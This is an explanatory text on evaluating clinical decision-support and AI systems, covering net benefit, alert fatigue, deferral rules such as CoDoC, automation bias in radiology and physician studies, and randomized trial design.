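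A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t. *Decision curve analysis* explains that, for a model that outputs probabilities, p_t determines both which patients are flagged and how much weight each false alarm gets. The plot should cover only values of p_t that someone could reasonably hold. For biopsies in men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, because they think no patient or doctor should demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. Many clinics already biopsy all these men, so the benefit of a model is the biopsies it avoids. In their invented example, using a model at a p_t of 10% is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

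Unlike the AUROC, net benefit also penalises poor calibration. If a model predicts a 4% risk for men whose true risk is 40%, they will decline biopsies they would have wanted.

### What net benefit leaves out

The formula has no term for staff time. At Tufts, the alert would flag about 140 of every 1,000 hospitalizations. If each alert took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 23 hours, or almost 70 minutes for each true case. Analysts can include this time in C_FP, which raises p_t. To account for the burden of running the model itself, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to test, if the test were perfect, to find one true case. If the answer is 500, the analyst subtracts 1/500, or 0.002, from the net benefit.

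Capacity is harder to include because it limits what happens after an alert. If an intensive-care unit has three free beds, a fourth correct alert for admission does not help the patient. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate the realized net benefit, which is the net benefit a hospital can achieve within such limits.

The formula also gives every true alert the same value, although an alert may be worth nothing if doctors are already treating the patient. It also assumes that staff act on each alert regardless of how many came before it.

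### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, pay less attention to each one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes it as a shift from deliberate judgement to habit. The review cites a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than ten, and overrode more alerts. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, so the alerts may not be the only cause.

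Because of fatigue, staff can end up responding to fewer true cases after a hospital lowers its alert threshold. Suppose a system raises 140 alerts, 20 of them true, and staff respond to 80% of them, so they reach 16 true cases. The hospital lowers the threshold and gets 300 alerts, 26 of them true. If staff now respond to only half, they reach 13 true cases, three fewer than before, even though the system flagged six more.

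Override rates vary widely. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites older research with a median override rate of 87% for warnings about drug interactions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

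A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. In 650 of the 742 overrides in the kidney study, the doctor said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These replies may have been excuses, but they are also sensible responses to a single high reading.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of them, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who already had such drugs on their record, but only 4% of the rest. This looks more like a judgement, possibly mistaken, that these patients could tolerate the drugs than like inattention. The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so doctors did not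 become steadily more dismissive.

Some overrides are correct. If an alert has a PPV of 14.5%, a doctor with perfect judgement would decline to treat about 85% of the patients it flags. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss true alerts. A hospital cannot detect this from the total number of overrides. It needs to measure the share of true alerts that staff override, which requires a reference standard for each alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also monitoring response times, the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

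The usual remedy is to send fewer alerts. The review of drug-interaction warnings describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and introduced stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept the rest.

### Rules for deferral

Another way to save experts' attention is deferral, a rule for when the system leaves a case to a human. In the full version, the system decides the rest itself, which makes it automation rather than decision support for those cases.

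Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea to Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and handing over a case carries a penalty of c. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so the model should answer only if q is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, q must be at least 90%. For a yes-or-no question, the model then answers "no" if the probability of "yes" is at most 10% and "yes" if it is at least 90%, and a human decides the cases in between.

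Chow's rule assumes that the human is equally useful for every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty. In their alternative, called learning to defer, the system learns from the expert's past decisions as well as from the right answers.

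Learning to defer aims to minimise the errors of the human and the model together. Write x for what the model observes, y for the right answer, h(x) for the model's answer and m for the expert's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not, and let 1{...} equal 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The system's loss is

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}].

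The loss is the share of cases in which whoever made the decision was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to defer to the expert whenever, given x, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. An expert who is less accurate than the model overall may still be the better choice for some cases. Replacing the expert's errors with a constant penalty c gives Chow's rule again.

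Training algorithms work by small adjustments, and this loss jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and use a smooth substitute:

−log(probability of y) − 1{m = y} × log(probability of "defer").

This loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the right answer, and to "defer" on cases where the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it produces the best rule.

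A less flexible model benefits from being trained together with the rule that decides which cases go to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of patients and an expert who is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group well. With joint training, the rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the model can be fitted to the smaller one.

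### CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested CoDoC, a system that works with a finished model and needs only the confidence score from it. The developers collected this score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. CoDoC uses these to estimate how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. It smooths the estimates because small datasets contain few true cases at any one score.

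The table compares sensitivity and specificity, in that order. The reference standard was biopsy for the mammograms and a laboratory test for tuberculosis.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, second dataset | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
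| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The UK test provides the strongest evidence, with 25,856 women and 414 cancers found within 39 months. At the setting in the table, recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The US result is less certain because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

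For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and for manufacturer 5 CoDoC only traded some sensitivity for specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained CoDoC on the test cases, which would normally invalidate the evaluation, and still found almost no gain, so no rule based only on those two systems' confidence could have helped much. A hospital can run the same check before it buys anything.

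All these results come from simulations that combined old readings with a model's scores. No radiologist worked through a list of deferred mammograms. The developers accept that prospective studies are still needed, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

### Where deferral fails

Deferral based on confidence cannot catch confident errors. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, a human would see almost none of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol made in the test of evidence-gathering models, because its confidence was nearly always at least 90%. CoDoC can learn that a model is unreliable at a certain score, but it treats all cases with that score alike, so if 3% of the cases scored at 0.99 are errors, it must defer every case with that score or none.

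The expert may also change. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) notes that the standard method relies on recorded decisions to model the expert's abilities. Suppose a system defers cases on which it would be right 80% of the time because the radiologist was right 85% of the time. If a new radiologist is right only 75% of the time on such cases, each 100 deferrals will produce five more errors than the model alone, instead of five fewer. CoDoC did improve the results of every UK reader whose opinions its developers had not used in training, but those readers worked in the same screening programme, and the test did not follow anyone whose skill declined.

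A deferral rule that works well sends the human mostly hard cases. Suppose a radiologist reads 800 easy scans at one minute each and 200 hard ones at three minutes each, for a total of 1,400 minutes. If the system takes all the easy scans, the number of readings falls by 80% but the workload falls by only 57%. CoDoC's reduction in readings may likewise overstate the time saved. The radiologist's accuracy may also change, for better or worse, when every scan is difficult.

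The queue also grows when conditions are unusual. During an outbreak of an unfamiliar infection, a model that estimates its uncertainty well will defer more cases, just when doctors have the least time. Each deferral then does more harm as the queue lengthens, but Chow's rule assigns every deferral the same penalty, c.

### When a human and a model can beat both

A human and a model together can outperform either one alone only if they make different errors and the system can exploit the difference. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible. It assumes that the human and the model are each calibrated over some, possibly coarse, grouping of the cases, and that the human gives an answer without a probability.

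They prove that a deferral rule must be able to identify every case in which the human is more likely to be right. This becomes harder as the human's knowledge becomes more specialised. In the extreme, the system would require such a detailed model of the human's judgement that the human might become unnecessary.

The main reason to involve an expert is that they may have information the model lacks, but a deferral rule that uses only the model's inputs can't identify the cases where they do. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and the model is correct for 75% of them. The doctor is correct for 95% of the 50 whose families she has spoken to and 45% of the others. Her average is 70%, so a rule based only on the records will leave all 100 to the model. Sending her the 50 whose families she has spoken to would raise overall accuracy to 85%, but the records don't show which 50 they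 are.

Combining the model's output with the human's answer avoids this problem because the human answers every case, but this gives up the labour savings. One method multiplies the model's odds by how many times more often the human gives that answer for true cases than for non-cases. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the doctor says "yes" four times as often for true cases as for non-cases. A "yes" then raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. This is correct only if, among patients with the same true diagnosis, the doctor's answer is unrelated to the model's. If both answers are based on the same shadow on an X-ray, the calculation counts that evidence twice.

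Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with images of skin lesions, using other models to simulate the humans. When the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model gave the best combined result. When the simulated human saw the same image as the model, combined accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated model. The best-calibrated model also never gave the best combined result when real people classified everyday photographs. A hospital could therefore make the combined prediction worse by improving its model's calibration.

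Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a result by Peng and colleagues on combining predictors that each supply calibrated confidence. No fixed rule for combining them can guarantee performance at least as good as the weaker predictor's, except trivial rules such as always following the same predictor. Some combinations can do better, but calibration alone does not ensure it, so a hospital has to test the combination on cases where it knows the model's output, the expert's answer and the truth.

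## How experts use a system's advice

Without a deferral rule, the expert sees the system's advice on every case and decides how to use it. The accuracy of the final decisions then depends on how often the expert decides correctly when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

### The arithmetic of reliance

Team accuracy, the share of cases in which the expert's final decision is right, is

team accuracy = P(system right) × P(final right | system right) + P(system wrong) × P(final right | system wrong).

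Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases. The expert makes the right final decision in 95% of the cases where the system is right and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. The expert's final decisions are then right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5%, of cases, slightly worse than the system alone. In every 1,000 cases, the expert corrects 40 of the system's 100 errors but replaces 45 of its 900 right answers with wrong ones.

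Spoiling a right answer is underreliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. The 60 errors that remain uncorrected are mostly overreliance, which means following advice that is wrong. (If there are more than two possible answers, an expert can also reject wrong advice and then choose another wrong answer.)

The table shows what the same expert would do to systems of different accuracy.

| System alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Team accuracy |
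|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

This expert improves any system that is less than about 89% accurate and makes any better one worse. A more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that an expert might wrongly reject, so the expert has to accept its advice more often to avoid lowering accuracy. An expert who still corrected 40% of the 98% system's errors could reject at most about one in 120 of its right answers without making the results worse.

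If the expert alone would be right in 80% of cases, 89.5% is a large improvement, so how well the team does depends on what it is compared with. Accuracy also counts every error equally. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a hospital should apply the formula separately to patients with and without the condition to get the team's sensitivity and specificity.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

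Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. The researchers call it augmentation when people do better with the AI than without it, and synergy when the combination does better than either alone. To compare experiments that used different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

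| Combination compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
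| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone would have outperformed the combination. The losses came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options, as they do in most decision support. People working with AI did significantly better on creation tasks, such as writing a text, than on decision tasks, but there were only 34 results for creation tasks and the average gain could be zero.

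Whether people or the AI performed better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design on different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. People alone classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI. The reliance formula gives bounds on how people used the AI's answers. The people judging reviews must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's right answers, since accepting them all would have given at least 73% accuracy. The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, since accepting all its right answers would have brought them only to 73%.

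Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if everyone judged equally well, because a more accurate AI leaves less to correct.

The meta-analysis has a narrower scope than its headline suggests. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance according to who was better at each part, and their average result was positive but far from statistically significant. Many participants were crowdworkers or students. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. The comparison with people alone also showed signs of publication bias, which may have inflated the +0.64.

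The choice of baseline is also debatable. Picking the better partner after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky, so synergy looks a little rarer than it is. Where the law requires a human decision, augmentation may be the more useful comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who catches rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat synergy as the most demanding of several goals for human oversight.

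The search ended in mid-2023, so it missed most experiments with language models. AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern in the last two rows of the table still holds, combinations will now lose accuracy in more tasks than they did in 2023, because the AI will more often outperform the person. Experiments with experts show how these losses arise.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

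*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The last column of the table combines the two published percentages into an overall accuracy for those 40 images.

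| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The supposed AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, and only the most experienced radiologists were right more often. Even they misjudged most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

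Radiologists still gave the wrong BI-RADS rating about a fifth of the time when the system's suggestion was right. Some of this is underreliance, but the ratings involve judgement, and the radiologists may have had good reasons for some of their disagreements.

These figures probably do not carry over to a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use an actual product. The radiologists had also seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the system. A real system should be wrong much less than 30% of the time, which would give radiologists fewer chances both to discover its weaknesses and to be misled.

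A later pilot study used a commercial product and errors it had actually made. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the AI's failure to flag these cancers led readers to overlook ones they had previously found. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze paused slightly less often and more briefly on these images, which suggests that they searched them less thoroughly.

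False alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because the product displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score reassured readers about something that had worried them. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the readers always worked without AI first and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. But readers who dismiss false alarms may still miss cancers that the system leaves unmarked.

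*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of the brain's blood vessels and found that false alarms misled the less experienced ones. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a vessel), the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers, but each group supplied only 30 such readings, too few to conclude that false alarms don't mislead experts.

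People may also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

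### Radiologists who misweight AI probabilities

Researchers study underreliance separately, under the name "algorithm aversion". De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that people rely on a system less after seeing it repeat a mistake, and that they are more willing to use it when they have some control over its output. They also note that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where the truth is in principle knowable, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts of what people will do.

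Experts can underuse a system and be misled by it in the same task. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probability for each condition. The reference standard was the combined judgement of five specialists in chest radiology. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, had an AUROC of 0.85 and ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did.

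The clinical history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own 18% closer to the AI's, but produced no significant improvement on average. The radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Reading with the AI also took 4% longer.

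To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds (final) = b × log LR (AI) + d × log odds (own).

Here "own" is the radiologist's probability without AI, and LR is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. An ideal radiologist would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own information. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

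Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely and the AI supplies new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct probability is then 90%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say 64%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came partly from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60% because of a shadow on the X-ray. The AI gives the same patient 30%. If it usually gives more than 30% to patients with such a shadow, the radiologist should be less worried. A radiologist who overlooks this will see that 30% is well above the base rate and raise the estimate to about 67% instead of lowering it.

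Giving the AI's output too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists perform worse, because someone who underweights new evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's output and what they already know can move them too far or the wrong way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows in theory that informative AI output can make decisions strictly worse when people misjudge this overlap.

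Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting the readings according to the model's predictions. The average distance from the panel's verdict fell by 0.095 in the 25% of readings where the AI should have helped. It rose by 0.042 in the 23% where a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move the wrong way, and by 0.032 in the other 52%, where such a radiologist would move the right way but possibly too far. Across all readings, the gains and losses almost cancel.

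The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. This is the same kind of rule as deferral and has the same weakness, because it was fitted to one set of readers and one AI. The panel used to define the right answer could also be wrong, though the results were similar under several other definitions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations.

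### Physicians and planted errors in language-model advice

A language model gives reasons along with its answer, and a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than a wrong number. Two randomized trials tested physicians on vignettes (short written cases), with errors planted in the model's advice. Both let the physicians choose whether to consult it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half received unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use conventional resources. Physicians who did not know which group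 each answer came from graded the diagnostic reasoning.

The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. Three of the six vignettes contained no errors, so these averages understate the effect of a wrong answer. If the errors did not affect results on those three, the share of right first choices must have fallen by about 29 percentage points on the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

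The trial compares good advice with partly bad advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. Physicians who noticed a planted error might also have started to distrust correct advice, so part of the measured loss could come from underreliance.

A second trial, described in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. All 72 physicians had training in AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious planted errors in three of six vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval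 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement might be smaller in practice. Other language models may easily notice an error that researchers inserted, but they could share many of ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

Planting errors in half the cases also means that distrusting the advice hurts accuracy less than it would if errors were rarer. Suppose a warning raises the share of wrong advice that physicians correct from 40% to 55%, but lowers the share of right advice that they keep from 95% to 90%. If half the advice is wrong, accuracy rises by five percentage points. If only a tenth is wrong, the same warning reduces accuracy by three points. The published summary gives only the overall score, so readers cannot tell whether physicians judged the advice more accurately or just trusted it less.

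### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

Experts using a real system sometimes do better. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

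The county later found a technical fault that had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017.

The screeners took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that should have been labeled high-risk, up from 58% before, while the total share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%. But their decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores displayed on their screens. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, and about 30% of the others. After these investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others,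 which suggests that the screeners had noticed real signs of risk.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except among the highest displayed scores, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. They overrode the high-risk label more often when it was mistaken, but still investigated 57% of those reports, compared with 66% of all reports that carried the label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides.

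The screeners had information that could reveal the errors. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which had the right data even when the tool had read it as zero. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work after the tool's introduction would do as well.

Screeners can probably overcome a technical fault more easily than an ordinary prediction error. Those who looked at the records saw the facts the model should have used, so they could reach the right decision without suspecting the score. If a model has the right data and still scores a family wrongly, the records may mislead the screener too. The comparison also treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only another prediction. The wrong scores came from an accident rather than random assignment,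 so the reports that received them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Testing the proposed remedies

A remedy for overreliance can easily increase underreliance, or the reverse, and overall accuracy may not reveal the change. Suppose explanations make the expert from the worked example more trusting, so that the expert keeps 98% of right advice instead of 95% but corrects only 13% of wrong advice instead of 40%. Team accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.13, or 89.5%, the same as before. A trial that measured only overall accuracy would show no effect from the explanations, although they had made the expert much less likely to correct the system's errors.

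This may be why explanations have helped so little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations did not significantly change synergy or the gain over people alone. Their meta-analysis did not separate right advice from wrong advice, so it is unclear whether explanations had no effect or had effects that cancelled out. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled users. They also cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand the system but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. In Allegheny County, the tool displayed only a score. The researchers think that displaying its inputs might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records.

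Displaying the system's confidence should in theory reduce both errors by showing experts when to be careful. Thomas Dratsch proposed it as one remedy after the mammography experiment, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. But its average effect in the meta-analysis was again not significant. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment always saw the AI's output as a probability, yet they still gave it too little weight and counted shared evidence twice. They did worst with the AI's uncertain predictions, which a display of confidence is supposed to make people treat with caution.

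Asking experts to judge a case before they see the advice might keep them from being led by it. Evidence from Agarwal and colleagues is indirect but discouraging. In one part of their experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. Another part separated the two readings by at least two weeks. The estimates of underweighting and double counting come from these two groups, so judging a case unaided first did not prevent either error. The experiment did not randomly compare judging first with seeing the advice at once, so judging first may still have some effect. It would probably reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, since people tend to defend an answer they have already given. It also lets a hospital that records both answers count how often doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the advice, and how often they did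 the reverse.

Forced reflection makes the expert stop and think before accepting advice, for example by requiring a written reason. The traffic light in the second physician trial had a similar purpose, but it also supplied new information from three other models, so the trial did not isolate the effect of reflection. The trial also did not report the effects on right and wrong advice separately. Allegheny County required extra effort only from screeners who wanted to reject a high score, which pushes people towards following the system. An office that wanted to reduce overreliance would also have to ask for reasons when staff agree with the system.

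Another way to encourage effort is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Dratsch recommends this, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which accountability reduced automation bias. Money seems to work less well. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists, chosen at random, a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy, and the bonus did not significantly change how the AI affected them.

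Training has not prevented either error. The physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even after 20 hours of instruction, though the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues underweighted the AI's predictions even though they had been given its performance figures, 50 example cases with its output and questions to check their understanding. About 60% of them already had experience with such tools.

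General experience is not a dependable remedy either. It reduced overreliance in the mammography experiment, but a later analysis of Agarwal and colleagues' data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Training might therefore work better if it showed doctors their own past errors alongside the system's, so that they learned whether to trust themselves or the system in a given kind of case. A trial of such training would need to include right and wrong advice in roughly the proportions that doctors will meet at work, and report the results for each.

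## Trials that measure decisions and outcomes

The experiments that gave radiologists and physicians advice with planted errors used old images and written cases, so the participants' mistakes affected no patients. These experiments show how experts respond to advice, but not whether patients do better once a hospital starts using the system. Doctors on a busy ward may never open the alert, or may follow good advice for patients who would have recovered anyway.

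In a trial, experts decide some people's cases with the system and similar people's cases without it, and researchers compare the two groups. The result reflects every step from data to outcome, including whether staff ignored the advice or received it too late. A disappointing result does not show which step failed, so good trials also record what the experts did with the advice.

### Choosing what to randomize

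A randomized trial assigns cases at random to be handled with or without the system, so the groups initially differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked.

Randomizing individual patients or cases gives the most precise result for a given number of people. Its main weakness is contamination, which occurs when a clinician who has learned from the system also treats control patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, saw such learning at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Penda's language-model tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes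 that triggered the alerts.

Suppose clinicians make errors in 20% of visits without a tool and 14% with it. After months of using it, they make errors in only 17% of visits when it is switched off. A trial that randomizes these clinicians' patients to visits with or without the tool will find a difference of three percentage points, half the true effect of six.

Randomizing clinicians avoids this, but it makes each patient less informative, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs

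1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many patients as one that randomizes them individually. With 91 patients per clinician and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 1.9, so 9,300 patients provide about as much information as 4,900 would in an individually randomized trial. Clinicians may also pass on what they have learned to colleagues in the control group. Randomizing whole clinics reduces that risk at a higher price. If the same 9,300 patients came from 16 clinics and ρ stayed the same, they would be worth only about 1,400.

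In a stepped-wedge trial, every site gets the system, one after another in random order. Sites still waiting for it show how outcomes change over time without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a trial of this kind at four stroke centres. Managers may accept this design more readily than one that denies some sites the system altogether. However, most of the early data come from sites without the system and most of the late data from sites with it, so the result depends on estimating the time trend correctly, which is difficult with only a few sites.

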